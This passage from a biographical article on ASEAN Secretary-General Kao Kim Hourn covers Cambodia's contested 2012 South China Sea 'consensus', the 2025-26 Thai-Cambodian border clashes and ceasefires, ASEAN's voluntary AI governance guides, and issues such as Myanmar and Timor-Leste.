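Indonesia's foreign minister, Marty Natalegawa, then visited five capitals in two days and got all ten members to accept six general principles, which Hor Namhong issued as chair on 20 July. The principles mention international law and self-restraint but not the shoal.

### The "consensus" of November 2012

ASEAN's leaders met in Phnom Penh on Sunday, 18 November. According to The Irrawaddy, Kao told reporters afterwards that the leaders had decided they "will not internationalize the South China Sea from now on". The Cambodia Daily reported him as saying that they would deal with the issue only through ASEAN's talks with China. In practice that meant keeping the United States and Japan out of it, as China wanted. This would have hurt the Philippines considerably, because it is an American ally and was looking for outside support.

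The next day Hun Sen told a meeting of leaders the same thing, and the Philippine president, Benigno Aquino, interrupted to object. According to Rappler, Aquino said that the Philippines and one other country had not agreed and that Hun Sen should not have promoted a consensus. His government repeated this in a letter to the other members. The Phnom Penh Post's *South China Sea consensus?* (2012) reports that his foreign secretary, Albert del Rosario, said the chair had turned various views about ASEAN unity into a consensus. China had already thanked ASEAN for its commitment.

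On 20 November del Rosario named Vietnam as the other country. Pham Binh Minh would not confirm this directly, but he left little doubt when he told reporters that the dispute was an international issue because it concerned regional peace and shipping lanes as well as territory. Others may have objected too. The Conversation reported that at least five members besides Cambodia opposed the declaration, though officials from Indonesia and Thailand avoided the question in public.

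Kao had softened his position by late Monday night. Barack Obama and Japan's prime minister had both raised the South China Sea with ASEAN's leaders that day. Kao confirmed that Obama had done so and said that every country's leader was free to raise any issue, which was hard to reconcile with what he had said on Sunday.

Kao may have reported Sunday's meeting in good faith. ASEAN diplomats often take consensus to mean that nobody feels strongly enough to block a decision, so a chair can take silence for consent. If the Philippines and Vietnam said little on Sunday, Cambodia may have believed it had a deal. But there was no consensus once Aquino objected, and Kao, who had helped write the consensus rule into the Charter, would have known that.

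Kao announced and defended decisions that others had made. Hor Namhong turned down the compromises in July, and Hun Sen, as chair, declared the consensus in November and repeatedly cut off discussion of the sea, according to The Conversation. In Thayer's account of the July talks, Kao spoke to the press but was not among the ministers who argued over the text. He may have given advice in private, but there is no evidence that he argued for or against either decision.

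### Was Cambodia serving China?

Many observers thought so at the time. China had given Cambodia more than $2 billion in aid and loans in recent years, and Chinese companies had invested $8 billion there since 2006, according to The Irrawaddy. An unnamed diplomat said that China had bought the chair. One journalist reported that Cambodian officials had shown the draft communiqué to the Chinese, who rejected it. Cambodia's ambassador in Bangkok called this slander, though Thayer noted that she did not directly deny it.

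The best evidence came from a Chinese scholar with links to the security ministry, who said that China had "co-ordinated very well with Cambodia" to keep the wording out of the communiqué. If that is right, Kao's denial may have been true in a narrow sense, because China would not have needed to put much pressure on a willing Cambodian government. Thayer concluded that Chinese influence had played a major part.

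The Cambodian government blamed the Philippines and Vietnam, accusing them of holding the communiqué hostage to their own quarrels. Phoak Kung, who co-founded a Cambodian research institute, made a more careful defence in RSIS's *The South China Sea Disputes* (2015). He argued that critics had singled out Cambodia for depending on Chinese money, although many other ASEAN governments wanted it too. He doubted that the meeting would have ended differently under another chair, but accepted that Cambodia should have handled it better.

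The claimant states deserve some of the blame. Vietnam rejected the phrase "disputed area" when Cambodia was ready to accept it, and del Rosario did not want it used for Scarborough Shoal either. But Vietnam and the Philippines later gave way, and Cambodia did not. Other members also wanted a strong text. Malaysia's minister called it "totally unacceptable" to leave out the South China Sea, and Singapore's said that silence would damage ASEAN. So it is hard to believe that a Malaysian or Indonesian chair would have let the communiqué fail over this.

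Cambodia's argument that the disputes were bilateral was also awkward given its own history. In 2008 it had gone to the Security Council and to ASEAN because it did not want to face a larger neighbour alone, and in 2012 the Philippines wanted much the same kind of help against China. Phoak Kung made the same comparison, and thought that smaller states did better when ASEAN and other outsiders helped to mediate.

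### Minister Delegate, 2013–2022

The events of 2012 did not harm Kao's career. He became Minister Delegate in September 2013, again serving two terms, and still dealt with ASEAN but now worked directly for Hun Sen. The foreign ministry kept its own minister, and published accounts do not make clear how the two offices divided the work.

Cambodia took ASEAN's chair again in 2022, a year after Myanmar's army overthrew the elected government. ASEAN's plan, the Five-Point Consensus of April 2021, called for an end to the violence and for talks among all the parties. Hun Sen tried a more personal approach and went to meet the junta's leader that January. In an interview for FPCI's *Policy to Watch* (2022), the Cambodian scholar Chhort Bunthang urged him to meet all sides and to follow the ASEAN Charter and the Five-Point Consensus, whatever his own methods.

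Kao assisted Hun Sen during that year, according to Thai PBS World, but it is unclear what he did or whether the approach to Myanmar was partly his idea. The crisis also revived the argument about the Charter he had helped to draft. In a November 2022 debate covered by the Centre on Asia and Globalisation's *Counterpoint Southeast Asia* (2022), the Singapore-based analyst Sharon Seah argued that the consensus rule in Article 20 had made ASEAN slow, dysfunctional and ineffective. Kao became Secretary-General less than two months later.

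## Secretary-General of ASEAN from 2023

### The appointment and the powers of the office

Hun Sen nominated Kao in July 2019, more than three years before the post became vacant. Under the ASEAN Charter, the office rotates among member states in alphabetical order, so Cambodia's turn came after Brunei's Lim Jock Hoi, and Kao had no rivals from other countries. ASEAN's foreign ministers agreed on him in August 2022, and its leaders endorsed him that November. His term began on 1 January 2023, according to The ASEAN Magazine's *Dr. Kao Kim Hourn* (2023), and Lim handed over to him on 9 January. Indonesia is next in the alphabet and should supply his successor in 2028.

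The Charter also requires the leaders to consider a candidate's integrity, ability and experience. But because the post rotates among member states, the home government, in this case Hun Sen's, effectively chooses the Secretary-General.

The Secretary-General has the rank of a minister but can't give ministers orders. Under the Charter, he monitors whether members carry out their agreements and reports to the summit every year. He attends the leaders' and ministers' meetings but has no vote. He can present ASEAN's views to outsiders, but only within guidelines and a mandate members have approved. Two states in a dispute may ask him or the ASEAN chair to mediate, but he has no power to make them accept.

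Under Article 11, the Secretary-General and his staff must "not seek or receive instructions from any government or external party outside of ASEAN". Someone could read this as covering only governments outside the group, but in the next paragraph each member promises not to try to influence the Secretary-General or his staff. This protection is limited because the Secretary-General serves "at the pleasure" of the heads of government, who can remove him.

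In a 2023 interview, Kao described his priorities as "The Six Ps": peace, prosperity, planet, people, partnerships and potential. They cover nearly everything ASEAN does, so they give little indication of what he would put first. He also asked for a "pragmatic, flexible, realistic approach" to ASEAN's work and said people's expectations of ASEAN were growing.

### The fighting between Thailand and Cambodia

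As a Cambodian official, Kao had worked on the border dispute around Preah Vihear in 2008. On 28 May 2025, in his third year as Secretary-General, Thai and Cambodian troops clashed and a Cambodian soldier died, the first death in a border clash since 2011, according to the South China Morning Post. On 6 June Anwar Ibrahim, Malaysia's prime minister and that year's ASEAN chair, called both countries' prime ministers to urge restraint and offer help. By mid-July neither country had formally asked ASEAN to mediate, according to The Nation's *ASEAN’s role in the Cambodia-Thailand conflict* (2025).

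In late July the Cambodian and Thai armies fought for five days. The clashes killed more than 40 people and displaced over 300,000, according to *ASEAN’s quiet diplomacy helped halt Cambodia-Thailand clashes* (Baharudin, 2025). Anwar brought Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet (Hun Sen's son), and Thailand's acting prime minister, Phumtham Wechayachai, to Kuala Lumpur, where they agreed to a ceasefire on 28 July. The United States and China backed the talks. Donald Trump had also told both governments that he would not make trade deals with them while they fought, so ASEAN was not solely responsible for the ceasefire.

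Defence ministers from the two countries met in Malaysia on 7 August to work out the details. On 26 October the two governments signed a fuller agreement, the Kuala Lumpur Joint Declaration, during the ASEAN summit. Trump presided over the ceremony, as the Henry Jackson Society's *ASEAN’s Ceasefire Collapses as Cambodia and Thailand Resume Fighting* (2025) describes. On 6 November Kao called it a "landmark and historic moment", according to The ASEAN Magazine's *ASEAN’s Agenda for the Future* (2026).

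Thailand suspended the agreement a few days later, after mines injured several of its soldiers on patrol. Beltran reported in the South China Morning Post that Thailand accused Cambodia of laying new mines, while Cambodia denied it and Hun Manet accused Thai soldiers of killing a civilian (*Asean monitors*, 2026, and an earlier article on the suspension).

Clashes on 7 December injured two Thai soldiers, and the next day the armies were fighting again. Each government accused the other of breaking the ceasefire. On 11 December the prime ministers of Malaysia, Thailand and Cambodia agreed to call a special meeting of ASEAN's foreign ministers, which took place in Kuala Lumpur on 22 December.

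Thailand brought three conditions to the meeting, set out in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement on the Special ASEAN Foreign Ministers’ Meeting* (2025). Cambodia had to declare a ceasefire first, Thailand's military had to be able to verify that the ceasefire was genuine, and Cambodia had to cooperate on clearing mines. The ministers could not impose terms on either side. They called for an immediate ceasefire and for both armies to pull back under ASEAN observation, according to The Nation's *ASEAN Intervenes as Thailand-Cambodia Border Conflict Intensifies* (2025), and left the details to the General Border Committee, a joint body of the two militaries.

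The committee's talks produced a second ceasefire, which began at noon on 27 December. The chair welcomed measures to reduce tension and a system for checking them in a statement that ASEAN (2025) published the same day. CIVICUS's *‘The ceasefire remains a temporary de-escalation, not stable peace’* says the preceding weeks of fighting killed over 100 people and displaced more than half a million. Beltran gives more than 100 deaths for the whole year, so the death toll is uncertain.

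### What Kao and the Secretariat did

Anwar did most of the mediating, and Kao has never disputed this. At a forum in Singapore in August 2025, Kao called the chair's decision to intervene "remarkable", according to The Star's *Cambodia-Thailand border clash a setback for Asean* (2025). Singapore's foreign minister called the clash a setback for ASEAN at the same forum.

The Secretariat's main job was to follow events on the border and report them to the foreign ministers. Kao also explained ASEAN's role in public. He told Baharudin that the causes of the fighting lay in the domestic politics of both countries, so ASEAN could help by containing it and giving the two sides room to talk. He said the mediation had taken effect within five days and showed that ASEAN was "still very much relevant".

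That was a reasonable description of July, but it looked less accurate by December. In August, Kao said he hoped the fighting would not happen again. In November he was more careful, saying that carrying out the agreement would need leadership on both sides of the border and from the Philippines as the next chair.

In a speech in Jakarta on 11 December, after the fighting resumed, he called on both countries to stop quickly. He said people on both sides were suffering greatly, according to Thairath Online's *ASEAN Secretary-General Kao Kim Hourn Urges Thailand and Cambodia* (2025). At the special meeting, he and the Malaysian foreign minister, Mohamad Hasan, discussed support for the chair's efforts. ASEAN's notice of his meeting with Cambodia's foreign minister, Prak Sokhonn, mentions only general subjects such as ASEAN unity and the peaceful settlement of disputes (ASEAN, 2025).

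ASEAN's summary of the special meeting, *ASEAN leaders underscored unity, restraint, and dialogue*, shows how the members saw the division of work between the chair and the Secretary-General. The ministers urged the two countries to use their own bilateral channels and the chair's good offices. They did not mention the Secretary-General's good offices, although the Charter provides for them. After the December ceasefire, the UN's *Statement attributable to the Spokesperson for the Secretary-General on Cambodia-Thailand* (2025) thanked Malaysia, China and the United States.

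### Could a Cambodian be neutral?

Kao's nationality was one reason to leave the mediation to the chair. At a seminar in Phnom Penh on 17 July 2025, a week before the heavy fighting, participants said that Thai distrust of a Cambodian Secretary-General would make it hard for him to help. Cambodians had similarly thought the Thai Secretary-General, Surin Pitsuwan, biased when the border dispute flared up in 2008. This is a Cambodian account of what Thais felt, though, and The Nation's report of the seminar gives no example of a Thai official refusing to deal with Kao.

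Kao told Baharudin that he had to be seen as "absolutely impartial, neutral" and that he did not represent Cambodia. He said he was open in his dealings with ministers from every member state. He added that Cambodian leaders had reminded him before he took office that "You're not Cambodia", though he is the only source for that conversation.

His public statements about the fighting were mostly even-handed. He addressed both governments and did not say who had fired first or laid the mines. In the August interview, while discussing nationalism and disinformation online, he mentioned that the Cambodian authorities had told people not to share provocative material. The published interview has no similar remark about Thailand, which might have annoyed a Thai reader, but this is thin evidence of bias. The larger difficulty was that Kao had served in the government of Hun Sen, who was still an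 important figure in the dispute.

The analysts at the seminar assessed ASEAN more than Kao. Aun Chhengpor, of the Cambodian research group Future Forum, expected ASEAN to be useful as a place to negotiate but not as a mediator. Po Sovinda, a strategic consultant, called its credibility in the conflict "questionable" and suggested that Japan might do better because both countries trusted it. Pou Sothirak, an adviser at the research centre CCRS, compared ASEAN to a parent ignored by a quarrelling couple and thought private talks had a better chance than public mediation.

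Aun's prediction was fairly close. Malaysia provided the venue and the pressure to talk, the two governments made the agreements, and the Secretariat stayed in the background. But Anwar did more than host, so Aun somewhat underrated what a determined chair could do. Kao had little power, so the outcome doesn't show that he performed badly, but it is also hard to credit him personally with either ceasefire.

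### The ceasefire in 2026

The December ceasefire has lasted longer than the July one, but on 6 January Thailand said that a mortar strike had wounded one of its soldiers. Cambodia called the strike an operational error. Eugene Mark, of Singapore's ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute, told CIVICUS that the ceasefire was only a temporary de-escalation.

ASEAN's most concrete contribution is its observer team. In August 2025, Anwar offered to send monitors if both countries asked, and Kao said every member could volunteer people for the team. The Philippines took over leadership of the team in 2026 as ASEAN chair. In late June, the team's 13 members visited both sides of the border, where each army showed them damage it blamed on the other. The observers can record such claims but can't enforce anything, and Beltran reported that analysts feared the two governments were using them for propaganda.

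Cambodia wants the ASEAN observer team to have a stronger mandate, according to Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Two Vietnamese Military Officers Join ASEAN Observer Team in Cambodia* (2026). Cambodia has a clear interest in this because it accuses Thailand of changing the border by force. In September Cambodia's deputy prime minister, Sok Chenda Sophea, said that Thailand was putting up barbed wire and permanent buildings on Cambodian land and evicting civilians, according to Agence Kampuchea Presse's *DPM Says Thailand Poses ‘Grave Challenge’ to Cambodia’s Territorial Integrity* (2026). He accepted that the ceasefire had stopped the armed clashes.

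Both countries have also taken their arguments outside ASEAN. In September, Thailand's foreign minister, Sihasak Phuangketkeow, told mediators in Singapore that Cambodia was spreading false stories to vilify Thailand, according to CNA's *Cambodia 'playing the victim', Thailand tells global mediators* (2026). Sihasak had also criticised Cambodia in the 2012 dispute.

On 24 November 2026, The Star's *Asean sec-gen warns of renewed Thai-Cambodian clashes* (2026) reported Kao's warning that the ceasefire could collapse into new fighting unless the two countries negotiated harder. He was much less hopeful than in August 2025 and again put the responsibility on both governments.

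### ASEAN and artificial intelligence

ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* in February 2024, a year into Kao's term. The guide advises companies and other organisations that build or use AI for civilian purposes, and advises governments on how to encourage good practice. Its seven principles include transparency, fairness, safety and accountability. The guide is voluntary and contains no penalties, and ASEAN has no law on AI.

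The most practical part of the guide covers how closely people should supervise an AI system. A person may approve each decision, watch the system and step in when needed, or let it decide alone. The guide tells organisations to choose based on how likely and how serious the harm from a mistake would be. A program that suggests films therefore needs less supervision than one that helps diagnose patients.

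The 2024 guide deals mainly with older kinds of AI, such as systems that classify or predict. In 2025 the ministers added an expanded guide on generative AI, which produces text, images and other material. It covers topics such as testing, reporting incidents and showing where content came from. Both guides are voluntary, so a member that wants binding rules has to make its own. Under Malaysia's chairmanship that year, members also worked on an AI safety network where governments could share knowledge and methods.

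These texts belong to the member states, and the Secretariat helps to prepare the meetings that approve them. The same is true of a joint statement that the heads of ASEAN's civil services adopted in August 2026. They promised to train officials to use AI and to protect personal data, according to Xinhua's *ASEAN civil service chiefs commit to AI, innovation for better public services* (2026). Hun Manet, who opened the meeting, said members were at different levels of development and each should adopt AI at a pace it could sustain. These differences help to explain why ASEAN prefers guides to binding rules.

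Kao's Six Ps of 2023 had no separate heading for technology, though AI would fit under prosperity or potential. In his interviews of August and November 2025, he discussed online disinformation, which AI can make worse, but not AI itself. He warned in August that nationalist memes and false stories had inflamed the border conflict, and in November he mentioned a Vietnamese proposal for an ASEAN task force on fake news. We can't infer from these remarks what rules for AI he would like.

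One of his deputies, Satvinder Singh, was more specific about AI in Chengdu in July 2026. He said ASEAN wanted "small and practical" AI that fits into local industries, not huge generative models that use a great deal of energy, according to 单 (2026), in *东盟副秘书长：寻求“小而实用”的AI解决方案以改善地区民生*. This suggests that the Secretariat cares at least as much about getting useful AI to ASEAN members as about regulating it.

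Singapore, the next chair, has similar priorities. It plans to promote shared AI tools and easier movement of data across borders in 2027, and wants more small firms to use AI (Baharudin, 2026, *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*). In *AI can unlock opportunities for ASEAN and China*, Shah (2026) reported from the November summit that China has proposed making 2027 a year of ASEAN-China AI cooperation.

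### Myanmar, Timor-Leste and the South China Sea

Kao said in 2023 that people wanted a "quick fix" for Myanmar and that ASEAN needed time. He has kept to ASEAN's peace plan, the Five-Point Consensus, and in November 2025 he disclosed talks about appointing an envoy for perhaps three years, instead of a new one each time the ASEAN chair changes. There is still no peace, and the war has killed 100,000 people by a UN estimate, according to AsiaOne's *ASEAN to continue 'constructive and principled engagement' with Myanmar* (2026). Min Aung Hlaing, who led the 2021 coup, is now president. ASEAN has barred Myanmar's military-backed leaders from its summits since 2021, and a senior Myanmar official attended the November 2026 summit in Manila. Thailand and several other members want closer contact with Myanmar. ASEAN's leaders kept the peace plan and agreed on "constructive and principled engagement",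 but proposals to change Myanmar's participation were still under discussion on the eve of the summit.

Timor-Leste's entry went better. In August 2025, Kao said its government had worked very fast and would be ready by October, when it joined. The whole government had to prepare, adopting ASEAN's treaties and training officials, much as Cambodia had done in the 1990s. Kao called Timor-Leste the eleventh and final member, since the Charter limits membership to Southeast Asia. He had also warned that ASEAN was now far more complex than when it last expanded, and that the work would continue after admission.

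Kao said in August 2025 that there was "a general consensus" to have the South China Sea code of conduct between ASEAN and China ready by July 2026, and he repeated the target that November. The Philippines wanted the code to be legally binding. ASEAN missed the July target, and in November 2026 Kao was still describing obstacles and the two sides had not settled which waters the code would cover, according to CNA's *ASEAN chief highlights unusually extensive haze talks* (2026). The coverage question matters because place names had already helped to block the communiqué of 2012. Kao now backs Singapore to finish the code as chair in 2027, his last year in office. He was due there on 1 and 2 December to prepare for its chairmanship with the prime minister, Lawrence Wong, according to Indonesia Tribune's *ASEAN Secretary-General to Visit Singapore for 2027 Chairmanship Preparations* (2026).
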